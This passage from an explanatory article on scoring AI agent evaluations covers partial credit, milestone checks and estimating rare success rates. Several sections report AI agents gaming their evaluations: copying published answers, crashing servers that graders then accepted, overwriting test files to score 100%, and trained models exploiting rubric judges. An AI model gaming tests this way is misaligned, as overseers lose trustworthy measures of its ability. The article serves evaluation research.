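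Many logs were too long for a judge to read directly, so one model summarised each log and a second model labelled the checkpoints from the summary. The team tried three summarisers with four judges and calculated the average kappa between each pair's labels and the human ones:

| Model that wrote the summary | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Grok 4.1 Fast as judge | GPT 4.1 Nano as judge |
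|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

The best pair, with a kappa of 0.72, came close to the agreement between people. Every judge that worked from Grok's summaries did worse than chance, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the technical evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the best judge in the table and one of the worst, depending on what it read, so we can't assume that a kappa measured for one set-up holds for another with the same judge. The 0.72 is also probably a little too high, because it is the highest of twelve results on the same runs.

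In the main comparison, ten models attempted every exercise three times, with at most 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, MiniMax-M1 22%, three other models 20% or 21%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, 5%. Average scores per exercise ranged from 10% to 25%. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain GPT-5.1 Codex Max's lead, but they could easily change the order of the four models between 20% and 22%. The team left out models that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so these April 2026 results did not show the best that agents could do even then.

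### Checklists tied to the task and its tests

DeepRed needed people who understood hacking to prepare the checkpoints for every exercise. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, from August 2026, describes a way for a model to write a checklist without inventing requirements. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the task's instructions and the official program that decides whether a run passes. It sees no runs and no sample solution, so it can't fit the checklist to a particular agent.

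Each item must quote the part of the instructions it comes from. If one of the official program's tests covers the requirement, the item must also name that test. A script rejects any item whose quotation isn't in the instructions or whose test doesn't exist. The model wrote 713 items for 87 tasks, between 4 and 15 per task. Existing tests covered 82% of the items, someone could have written a test for another 15%, and 3% needed judgment. The quotations and test names show where each item came from, but they can't reveal a requirement that both the instructions and the tests left out.

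A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, then reads the log of a run and answers yes, no or abstain for each item. Only the output of tools and the contents of files count as evidence, so an agent gets no credit for writing that it has saved a spreadsheet. If the log never shows what is in the spreadsheet, the judge has to abstain on the items about its contents. The score is

yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

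Abstentions are excluded from the score, so an agent with four yes answers, two no answers and two abstentions scores 67%. Counting abstentions as failures would lower this to 50%. In the experiments, doing so widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.34 to 0.45, but it would have penalised agents for incomplete logs. However, excluding abstentions gives a perfect score to an agent with one yes and seven abstentions, so the score should be reported alongside the share of items the judge could decide.

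The checklist's measured accuracy is modest. In 69% of comparisons, it scored a run that passed the official program higher than one that failed, with ties counted as half. When the same judge gave each run a single overall mark, the figure was 62%, and the uncertainty interval for the difference just includes zero. People who compared runs of the same task agreed with the checklist's ranking 73% of the time and with the ranking from overall marks 61% of the time. The checklist therefore seems better than the overall mark, but still unreliable for comparing any single pair of runs.

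Another experiment tested whether the judge used the evidence at all. The researchers took 218 items with a yes answer and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with something plausible but wrong. The judge changed its answer to no for 73.5% of the items, abstained on 4.6%, and still answered yes for the remaining 22%.

Some failures cannot be detected from the log alone. People who saw only the logs rated successful runs 8.9 out of 10 for progress and failed runs 7.9. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42% of items and gave equal scores to both runs in 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run. Adding the official result as one more item guards against this. A run with nine yes answers that fails the official program then scores 9/10 instead of a misleading 9/9.

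### Credit without progress

Some checks pass before the agent has done anything, such as those in *MacAgentBench* that existing files are undamaged. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent returning only empty replies scored 38% on these airline tasks, more than an agent using GPT-4o. In seven of the ten tests they examined, a pass was not reliable evidence that the agent had done the task.

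The same flaw turns up in newer tests. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulation of drug research, awards 15 points to an agent that proposes no targets when the data contain none. Eight runs earned those points, but six of them had submitted nothing at all.

Evaluators can catch this by scoring an agent that does nothing. *Anchor* (2026) did so on 300 tasks in business software, and the agent scored zero on all of them. It also ran known correct solutions, which got full marks on every task, confirming that the tasks were solvable. Checks for unwanted damage are still useful, but they should subtract points or veto a pass rather than add points.

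Where credit is permanent, agents can also collect points for steps they later undo. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) built pairs of runs with equal real progress, with one run in each pair designed to collect extra credit. Under a rule that rewarded any milestone reached at any time, the designed runs scored 0.252 higher on average. The rule missed all 14 cases in which a completed step was reversed. Evaluators who score peak progress should check the milestones again at the end and publish both the peak and final scores. They should also confirm that the agent itself caused each result.

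An agent with internet access may look up the solution instead of working it out. CAISI found agents that had copied answers from published walkthroughs of hacking exercises or looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Other agents crashed a server by overloading it, and the grader accepted this even though they had not used the weakness the task was about. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most tests, but attempts were much more common.

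An agent can pass every milestone by copying a solution, and when the milestones come from public walkthroughs, the solutions are online. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered walkthroughs and hidden answers out of the agents' search results. They read runs by hand and found no leaks through the search tool, but they could not rule out that models had seen the walkthroughs in training.

Reading the transcripts also helps. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for known kinds of cheating. People then confirmed each success that CAISI reported, although the search could still have missed some cheating. The grader needs protection as well. In one software test, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. On SWE-bench Verified, agents that edited the tests gained nothing, because the evaluators restored the original files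 before grading.

### When partial credit becomes a training reward

Developers use partial credit in training for much the same reason evaluators use it in tests. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training strengthens what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails and scores zero, the model learns nothing from the task.

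Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, solve this by running the task's final checks after every turn. They use only checks that fail at the start, so an idle agent earns nothing. If Φₜ is the share of checks that pass after turn t, the reward for that turn is

rₜ = 0.5 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others, so there are three changes to check. Each correct change earns about 0.17 points, and undoing one subtracts the same amount. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing. Finishing the task earns 1 more point. An attempt that makes two of the changes scores 0.33 and a complete one scores 1.5, so partial progress can never score higher than success.

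They tested this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. Their smallest model finished 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% under the best method that rewarded only finished tasks. For the largest model the two figures were almost equal, at 78.7% and 78.5%. Larger models fail less often in training, so partial credit has less to add.

A variant of the method shows how training can change what a progress score means. Ma and colleagues added the final progress to the score of the whole attempt, without crediting the turns that produced it. During parts of the smallest model's training, failed attempts under this variant passed more checks than failed attempts under ordinary training. Yet the model trained with the variant finished 65.4% of the test tasks, compared with 66.3% for the model trained the ordinary way. Anyone judging by partial credit on failed attempts alone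 would have wrongly expected the variant to increase the number of finished tasks.

The results can be worse when a model judge awards the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions to collect as many rubric points as possible. Its answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than its answers before that training, when judged on separate criteria from physicians. One answer about an emergency advised calling an ambulance only after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same rubric items so that related ones had to be met together recovered a third of the lost quality.

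In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge had given high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct, so the researchers made it quote supporting text for every item about content and removed the credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, because training scores had diverged from independent measures of quality late in training.

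A model that has never trained on a milestone usually passes it by doing the work. After training on it, the model may also have learnt other ways to pass the check, so the same score is weaker evidence of ability. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* warns against using its own checklists as rewards because each item is a small, clearly worded target that an agent could learn to satisfy with faked evidence. Ma and colleagues reduce this danger by measuring progress from the state of the environment rather than from the agent's claims, but an agent can still earn reward by exploiting flaws in the checks.

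An evaluator should ask whether the developer trained the model on the milestones or similar ones, and should keep some tasks and checks private. If progress scores rise on the tasks used in training but stay flat on the private ones, the rise is no reason to expect that the agent will soon solve a new task.

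## Why a high progress score can come with few finished tasks

An agent can have a high progress score and never finish the task, even when every check is accurate. Runs that fail partway still earn credit toward average progress, but the end-to-end success rate depends only on how many runs get past the last step.

Suppose two agents attempt a ten-step task in which a run ends at its first failure and each step is worth a tenth of the score. A steady agent passes every step with probability 0.9. A blocked agent always passes the first six steps and never passes the seventh. If Rₖ is the share of runs that get past step k, then on a task with n steps

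average progress = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

end-to-end success rate = Rₙ

For the steady agent, Rₖ is 0.9ᵏ, so it averages 59% progress and finishes 35% of its runs. The blocked agent averages 60% and finishes none. Anyone who saw only the progress scores would rank the blocked agent slightly higher.

The share of surviving runs cannot rise from one step to the next. On a task like this, the success rate is therefore never higher than average progress, but it can be far lower. If average progress is 90%, the success rate could be 90%, if all the failures happen at the first step, or zero, if every run fails at the last step.

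### The position of the hardest step

Suppose an agent always passes nine of the ten steps and passes the remaining, hard step 20% of the time. It finishes 20% of its runs wherever the hard step is, but its progress score depends almost entirely on that step's position.

| Position of the hard step | Average progress | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Fifth | 52% | 20% |
| Last | 92% | 20% |

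The early steps of a task are often the easy ones. A hacker identifies the services on a machine before breaking into it, and a booking agent reads the calendar before it pays for anything. Many unsolved tasks therefore resemble the lower rows of the table, and agents earn a lot of credit before they reach the part that makes the task hard.

The score can then barely move when the agent starts finishing the task. If a new version of the blocked agent passes the seventh step and all later steps in one run out of ten, average progress rises from 60% to 64%. That looks like noise, but the agent has gone from never finishing the task to finishing it 10% of the time.

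Weighting the ten steps equally hides all this because the seventh step then counts as only a tenth of the task. Suppose an expert needs one hour for the first six steps together, eight hours for the seventh and one hour for the last three. An agent blocked at the seventh step has completed 60% of the steps but only 10% of the expert's work. Expert time is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model, but it doesn't change when an evaluator splits the easy part into more steps.

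### Pass rates at each step

Real agents do get stuck this way. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Mind2Act World, a test with 30 tabletop tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. In a task to restore a whiteboard, 299 of 300 runs by G0.5, a robot-control model, ended before the robot had lifted the board off its stand. In a bridge-building task, the same model never grasped a piece in 202 of 300 runs. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot through software tools, failed all 30 of its tray-carrying runs while lifting the tray.

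Such blocks become visible when evaluators report the pass rate at each step among the runs that reached it. For 100 runs of the two agents, the rates would look roughly like this:

| | Reached step 7 | Passed step 7 | Reached step 10 | Passed step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 53 | 48 (90%) | 39 | 35 (90%) |
| Blocked agent | 100 | 0 (0%) | 0 | unknown |

The table shows that the steady agent needs to become more reliable at every step, while the blocked agent has a single problem. Huang and colleagues plan to report their results in this form. It also keeps a task from looking harder merely because it has more steps.

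The success rates for later steps are based on fewer runs, so evaluators should also publish the number of runs behind each rate. In ten runs of the steady agent, only about four would reach the last step. Those runs may also have had easier versions of the task, which would make the late steps look easier than they are. If no run gets past a step, there are no data on the steps after it, and evaluators need to start the agent from a prepared state beyond that step to measure them.

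Plotting the score from each run would also separate the two agents, even though their averages are almost equal, and it requires no extra data. The blocked agent scores exactly 0.6 every time, while the steady agent gets through fewer than five steps in 41% of its runs and all ten in 35%.

### Progress and completion in three benchmarks

Published progress scores range from far above the completion rate to almost equal to it, and one is below it. The figures below come from KNOWS, a test of web research and office documents by Gill and colleagues, MemoryArena by He and colleagues, and Mind2Act World. Progress is the average fraction of checkpoints passed in KNOWS, the share of subtasks passed in MemoryArena, and a task-specific score in Mind2Act World, so rows can be compared only within a benchmark.

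| Tasks | System | Progress | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOWS, spreadsheets | Comet | 73.0% | 0% |
| KNOWS, documents | Comet | 68.7% | 12.0% |
| MemoryArena, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 12% |
| MemoryArena, shopping | GPT-5.1-mini | 58% | 1% |
| MemoryArena, web search | Keyword search of old notes | 9% | 28% |
| MemoryArena, web search | MemoRAG | 21% | 22% |
| Mind2Act World, memory | GPT-6 Astra | 53.9% | 52.7% |
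| Mind2Act World, memory and action combined | GPT-6 Astra | 13.3% | 12.0% |

Comet finished three of the 110 KNOWS tasks, all of them documents, although it made more progress on spreadsheets. Progress exceeds completion partly because a task is finished only if every check passes. The median task has 23 checks, and an agent with the same independent chance of passing each one would need a 97% chance per check to finish half of such tasks. Comet passed 83.2% of the checks that compare exact values but only 65.2% of those on layout, and one misplaced picture is enough to fail a slide deck.

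The other six systems in KNOWS finished no tasks, so they can be ranked only by their progress scores, which sometimes give different rankings. GPT-5.5 without screenshots fully completed more checkpoints than Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots (20.6% against 16.7%), but had a slightly lower average checkpoint fraction (41.9% against 42.5%).

In MemoryArena's shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases that have to fit together, such as a television and then a stand of the right size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the purchases right. If it had an independent 79% chance on each purchase, it would have completed 24% of the tasks, twice its real rate. Uneven difficulty could explain the shortfall, because for a given average pass rate, an agent is most likely to pass a series of independent steps when they are all equally hard. MemoryArena does report that success fell at later subtasks for every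 method tested.

The method with the highest progress score does not always finish the most tasks. In MemoryArena's web search, keyword search finished the most tasks, while MemoRAG, which condenses its notes before searching them, made more than twice as much progress but came fourth on finished tasks. On the physics problems, the method with the most progress (68%) finished 50%, while two others each finished 60%, a difference of only two problems out of 20.

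On Mind2Act World, the same systems lead under both measures. Among lower-ranked systems, a robot-control model called X-VLA finished more runs than π0.5 (7.0% against 6.4%) but had a lower overall score (6.2 against 7.6), partly because the combined tasks make up half of the score. On those tasks, no system's progress score was more than 1.5 points above its success rate. The gap is small because most failed runs ended before earning any significant credit.

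### Proofs marked out of seven

Mathematics competitions have long given partial credit. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants can earn up to 7 points on each of six problems. The marking schemes can account for the hardest step by weighting steps unequally. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme that gives a proof 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further steps. A proof that stops after the first of those three steps gets at most 3 points, and one with a flaw in the final step gets at most 5.

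Experts marked 435 proofs by three leading models of early 2025. Even the strongest models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Average marks ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the contest. An average of 3 could come from many half-finished proofs or from a mixture of zeros and sevens.

Other results suggest that the mixture is closer to the truth. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) advises graders to give 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for a mostly wrong one with some relevant results, and 0 otherwise, though they may use the numbers in between. On six reworded problems from the 2024 IMO, four models each scored 2.4%, or one point out of 42, and two others scored zero. So of the 36 proofs, four got 1 and the other 32 got 0.

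Stronger systems also had few marks in the middle. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google's system scored 35 points in 2025, with full marks on five problems and therefore nothing on the sixth. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the official graders gave a system built on the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra 7, 7, 1, 7, 7 and 1 in 2026, so its only two partial marks were the lowest possible.

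These marks give little sign that partial credit comes before full solutions. The 2025 system scored no points on the problem it missed, and a year later The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that four models scored 42 out of 42 on the new IMO. This comparison is only suggestive because the problems change every year. A proper test would follow successive models on the same problem, but Problem 3 of 2026 shows that even then the marks might reveal little. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest, while none of 18 runs by weaker models solved Problem 3. The report gave 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if an essential step was left unproved. The Nemotron system's proof of the same problem earned 1 point.

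Reading failed proofs may give more warning of later success than their marks do. No model did well at first on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports its author's view at the time that models such as o3-mini had much of the "raw material" for many of the problems, including a hard one that Google's Deep Think later solved. This is one reader's forecast, but it was made before Deep Think solved the problem.

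Small differences in marks are also unreliable. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts mark 48 proofs containing deliberate errors. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%, so a rise from 1 to 2 on a single proof is little evidence of progress. Model graders can also give too much credit to failed attempts, which are the ones that matter for unsolved problems. Two separate sets of model graders gave the Nemotron system about 32 points instead of 30, and all of the excess came from the two problems it had failed.

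Despite this noise, partial marks contain information that a pass/fail judgment omits. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues used a model grader to choose the best of 16 proofs of each problem. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points when the grader gave marks out of seven and 2.48 when it gave only a pass or fail. Choosing by the experts' marks gave an average of 4.62.

The meaning of a mark also depends on the scale. *PACE* (2026) grades work on research problems on a seven-point scale and gives 3 or 4 points for a substantial partial result that leaves an essential part of the argument open. Similar work might get 1 under the four-mark guideline for olympiad proofs. Research problems matter more now that models do so well at olympiads. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe replacing the competition problems on their MathArena platform with questions from recent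 papers. Their new tests check final answers, responses to false claims and computer-verified proofs, so no expert has to award points.

### Scores as curves over spending

Every score also depends on how much money, time or how many tokens the evaluator allowed for the run. A published result usually gives the score for only one such budget.

Comparing two agents at a single spending limit can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that agent A scores 40% after spending $10 and 45% after $100, while agent B scores 20% after $10 and 70% after $100. A test with a $10 limit favours A and doesn't show that B would overtake it with more spending. An evaluator can also fix a score and report how much each agent spends to reach it. For an unsolved task, a full score may be unreachable at any cost, but the cost of reaching each milestone is still informative.

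A common remedy is to raise the budget until the score levels off, but a score that has levelled off may still rise later. The Nemotron system had found all six of its submitted proofs within 100 minutes, and its score then stayed flat until the official limit of four and a half hours. Moshkov and colleagues let it continue. After 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians marked at 4 out of 7 instead of the official 1. The extra search took 610 million tokens and did not improve Problem 3. Stopping at the official limit would have hidden this difference between the two problems.

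A larger budget only helps an agent that uses it. In Mind2Act World, each language-model agent could make up to 150 decisions per run. GPT-6 Astra failed 589 runs and gave up in 459 of them, often after its motion planner had rejected the requested movements. In 264 of the 459, it had used no more than 100 decisions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used up its decisions in 286 of its 900 runs. A higher limit might therefore help DeepSeek, but it wouldn't help GPT-6 Astra in runs where it gives up early. Evaluators should record why each run ended, because otherwise a flat curve could mean either that the agent can't do more or that it didn't try.

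Cheap agents can also make many attempts for the price of one expensive run. The average cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate:

| Agent | Cost per run | Runs finished | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $25.13 | 34.6% | $72.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $1.12 | 4.7% | $24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $1.24 | 6.6% | $18.9 |

By this measure, DeepSeek is the best of the three and GPT-6 Astra the worst. But DeepSeek's successes all came from ten of the 30 tasks, and it finished none of its 300 runs on the combined tasks, while GPT-6 Astra finished 36. Retrying is good value for money on tasks that an agent sometimes completes, but if a task has a step the agent never passes, each further attempt costs more without raising the score.

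An evaluator can draw the curve by recording the score at intervals during one long run or by making a separate run at each budget. One long run takes less compute, but the two methods can give different scores. An agent that knows it has an hour may go straight for a rough solution, while one with a week may spend the first hour exploring and have no solution by the end of it. For a fair comparison, evaluators should tell the agent its budget and how it will be scored, and make separate runs at the budgets that matter most.

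## Estimating rare success by multiplying milestone success rates

Evaluators can estimate an agent's probability of completing a task, which a progress score doesn't measure, by multiplying its pass rates at separate milestones. Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Mary Phuong introduced this method in 2024 to find out how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks, such as setting up their own infrastructure, even if they succeeded too rarely for a test to show it. The method works when every successful run has to pass the same milestones in the same order. On other tasks it tends to underestimate the probability, which is worse than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous.

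### How the method works

The evaluator

1. lists the milestones in the order in which the agent must pass them,
2. sets up a prepared start for each one,
3. runs the agent several times from each start, until it passes or fails the next milestone,
4. multiplies the pass rates.

For a task with n milestones, Højmark and colleagues write this as

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that an agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. Suppose the booking agent finds the meeting in 90% of its runs. From prepared starts, it chooses a suitable flight 40% of the time, fills in the form correctly 50% of the time and pays 10% of the time. Its estimated success rate is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.8%.

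Phuong's team ran its agents ten times from each start. The team then reported an upper limit, a value that the true success rate has a 97.5% chance of falling below, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explain. The calculation assumes that, before the test, every pass rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This assumption has a large effect with few runs. One pass in ten gives an expected pass rate of 2/12, or 17%, and an agent that passes no milestone still gets an estimate above zero.

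### Why the product is more precise

Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each one time in twenty. Its true success rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, or 0.25%. If an evaluator makes 100 full runs, the chance of no successes is (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or 78%. A single success would give an estimate of 1%, four times the true rate, so 100 full runs cannot give an accurate estimate.

Only about five of the 100 runs get as far as the second milestone, so the evaluator learns a lot about the first milestone and almost nothing about the second. With a prepared start, the agent can attempt each milestone 100 times, and the chance that either set of attempts contains no passes is only about 1%.

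The gain in precision follows from the variances. With N full runs and a true success rate p, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/N = 0.0025 × 0.9975/100 ≈ 0.0000249

By the same formula, the estimated pass rate for each milestone has a variance v of 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.000475. If the two estimates are independent and the true pass rates are a and b, the variance of their product is

a²v + b²v + v² = 2 × 0.0025 × 0.000475 + 0.000475² ≈ 0.0000026

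This is about 9.6 times smaller. The standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error, falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points. That is still large compared with a true rate of 0.25%, but small enough to distinguish this agent from one that succeeds 2% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance, as long as all the milestones are necessary and the estimates are independent. Their proof leaves out the small v² term. Without it, the gain in this example would be 10.5 instead of 9.6, but the result holds with the term included.

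Each added milestone helps further, but by less than the one before. The table assumes a true success rate of 1 in 400, equally hard milestones and 100 attempts at each.

| Milestones | Pass rate at each | Variance compared with 100 full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9.6 times smaller |
| 4 | 22% | 27 times smaller |
| 8 | 47% | 43 times smaller |
| 16 | 69% | 53 times smaller |

The comparison overstates the milestone method's advantage if the evaluator stops each full run at its first failure. In the two-milestone example, 100 full runs would contain only about 105 attempts at a milestone, while the milestone method uses 200. With 200 attempts, the evaluator could make about 190 full runs, and the gain in variance would shrink from 9.6 times to about five. Someone also has to build the prepared starts. But agents that have failed often carry on until they use up their budget, and cutting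 those runs short saves a lot of money.

The milestones should also be about equally hard. If the two pass rates were 1/4 and 1/100, the variance would be only 3.8 times smaller than with full runs, and if the agent always passed one of the milestones, there would be no gain. It therefore helps to add milestones that divide the step where the agent fails, but adding easy ones to the beginning of a task achieves little.

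### The older technique behind it

Statisticians call this approach multilevel splitting or subset simulation. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces it to the 1950s, when researchers used it to simulate the transmission of particles and the shapes of long molecules. Very few simulated particles reach the far side of a thick wall. But if researchers mark several depths in the wall, copy the particles that reach each depth and drop the others, they keep plenty of particles to follow. Multiplying together the fractions that get from each depth to the next gives an estimate of the probability of getting through the wall.

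Engineers use the same method to estimate the probability of rare breakdowns. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version for communication networks in which the simulator saves a checkpoint whenever a run reaches a new level. The checkpoint must include everything needed to restart the run. For an agent, that would mean the full transcript and the state of the machine it was working on.

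The older methods usually have a continuous measure of progress, such as depth in the wall, so adaptive versions can choose the levels during the simulation so that a fixed share of the runs gets past each one. Cérou and Guyader show that, with many samples, the adaptive versions are as precise as fixed levels placed in the best positions. Evaluators of agents rarely have such a measure, so they choose the milestones by hand and may not know how hard each one is until they have paid for the runs.

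### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked the method against the real success rates of agents on ten tasks, six attempted by GPT-4o and four by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks involved writing code, using a terminal and solving logic or mathematics problems, and the team chose ones in which each step depended on the result of the previous one. In one task, the agent had to go through a series of folders, solving a puzzle in each to find the next file. The agents submitted their intermediate answers so that a program could check the milestones. The team made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

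They graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer to every milestone in the right order. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted, which is closer to what matters outside a test. The results for three of the tasks were:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs with all milestones in order | Full runs with the right final answer |
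|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Folder puzzles | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Volume of freon | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |

Under the strict rule, the success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the estimate was too low on all seven.

Both success rates come from the same full runs, so the gap between them is the share of runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. This share was 33 runs in 100 for both the folder puzzles and the freon task. On the simplest task, in which the agent repeatedly doubled a number, there were no such runs, and the estimate of 95.2% was close to the actual rate of 96%.

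Some of the seven misses could be due to chance, because 100 full runs do not give an exact success rate either. On two tasks the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the upper limit. But the estimate was lower than the final-answer success rate on all ten tasks, which is strong evidence of a bias. The size of that bias for rare successes is much less certain, because nine of the ten tasks had a success rate of at least 20% even under the strict rule. An expert-choice method that the team tried on the same tasks underestimated success even more.

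### Why successful runs went uncounted

The most basic reason the milestone method can underestimate success is that an agent may reach the goal by another route. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that when several paths lead to success, the chance of success combines the probabilities of all of them. Suppose an agent books a flight through the airline's website, passing every milestone, in 0.25% of its runs, and through a travel agency's chat service in another 1%. Its true success rate is 1.25%, but the milestone method estimates 0.25%. More runs would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

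This happened in the ten-task test, where one task was to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon. The milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour, a valid method that never produces the number the grader checked for.

Agents can also complete the right steps in a different order. For example, a programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them. If the milestones prescribe one order, most good solutions count as failures. An evaluator could accept any order, but could then no longer simply multiply one success rate per milestone, because the chance of fixing one bug may depend on which others the agent has already fixed.

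Sometimes an agent skips a step. One of the tests had a milestone with twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing correctly. A lucky guess arguably doesn't show the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. But a skipped step may have been unnecessary, like the intermediate questions in MemoryArena's web searches.

The last cause is progress that the grader doesn't detect. An agent may complete a step but submit the result in the wrong format or forget to submit it. Models in the test could also sometimes predict the output of a long program without running it. Better checks can fix much of this, but they can't make a milestone necessary if the task can be done without it.

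The first three problems are likely to grow as agents improve. Højmark and colleagues argue that a fixed list of milestones misses more solutions on complex tasks, and a stronger agent may find more of these solutions. The milestone estimate could then stay the same from one model to the next while the real success rate rises.

### Human-written starts and the agent's own work

Strictly, the pass rate for a later milestone should be an average over all the situations the agent might be in after completing the earlier steps. The evaluator can approximate this by writing one good solution to those steps and starting every run from it, as Phuong's team did, or by continuing the agent's own successful attempts.

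Højmark and colleagues took the second approach. They ran the agent until it submitted an answer to the first milestone, then saved the transcripts of the attempts that passed. For each attempt at the second milestone, they picked one of those transcripts at random and let the agent continue from it. The limit of 30 messages for the whole task included those already used in the transcript, so an agent that used many on the first milestone had fewer left for the second, as it would in a full run.

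The choice greatly changed the estimate for the one task that fell outside its interval under the strict rule. The task required GPT-3.5 Turbo to change a small program, run it, and change it again based on the output. Only seven of its 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and those seven produced poor code. Continuing from them gave an estimated success rate of 0.1%, compared with a measured rate of 1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Dividing each estimate by the 7% pass rate on the first milestone implies that the agent passed the second more than half the time from the human's code and perhaps one time in a hundred from its own.

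The two kinds of start can give estimates 43 times apart (0.1% and 4.3%), and 100 full runs are too few to tell which is better. The measured rate of 1% is a single success in those 100 runs, so it doesn't establish that one estimate was ten times too low and the other four times too high. An agent with a real success rate of 4.3% would succeed at most once in 100 runs about 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once about 10% of the time.

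#### When few attempts survive

Continuing from the agent's own work is risky when only a few attempts pass the first milestone. Suppose that one in five successful attempts at the first milestone leaves clean code, from which the agent passes the second milestone 25% of the time. The other four leave messy code, from which it never passes. The average pass rate is 5%, as in the earlier example. But if only five attempts pass the first milestone, there is a 33% chance that none of them left clean code. The estimate would then be zero, however many times the evaluator continued from them. Making more attempts at the first milestone reduces this risk.

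The variance calculation above treats the two milestones as independent, so it does not cover this. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that the standard engineering formula for splitting ignores the same dependence. Error bars from that formula are too narrow when many later runs descend from a few earlier ones.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that a broad family of splitting methods gives the right answer on average, no matter how few copies it uses. But someone who can run only one repetition may still get an estimate that is far off. In their simulations, a particle could cross from one valley to another through an upper or a lower channel, and each repetition used 100 copies. When they measured progress by horizontal position, the copies crossed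 only through the lower channel in 98% of the repetitions with a nonzero estimate. The average estimate from these repetitions was about 0.55 in a billion, while the true probability was about 1.7 in a billion. In fewer than one in a thousand, the copies crossed only through the upper channel, and the estimates were more than a thousand times too high.

When the team instead measured progress by distance from the starting point, about half of the repetitions found each channel and the estimates were similar. Bréhier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing results from different measures of progress. An evaluator of agents could do the same by writing two lists of milestones for one task and multiplying the success rates in each. If the two products differ by more than their error bars, at least one is wrong.

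#### When the start is too tidy or too strange

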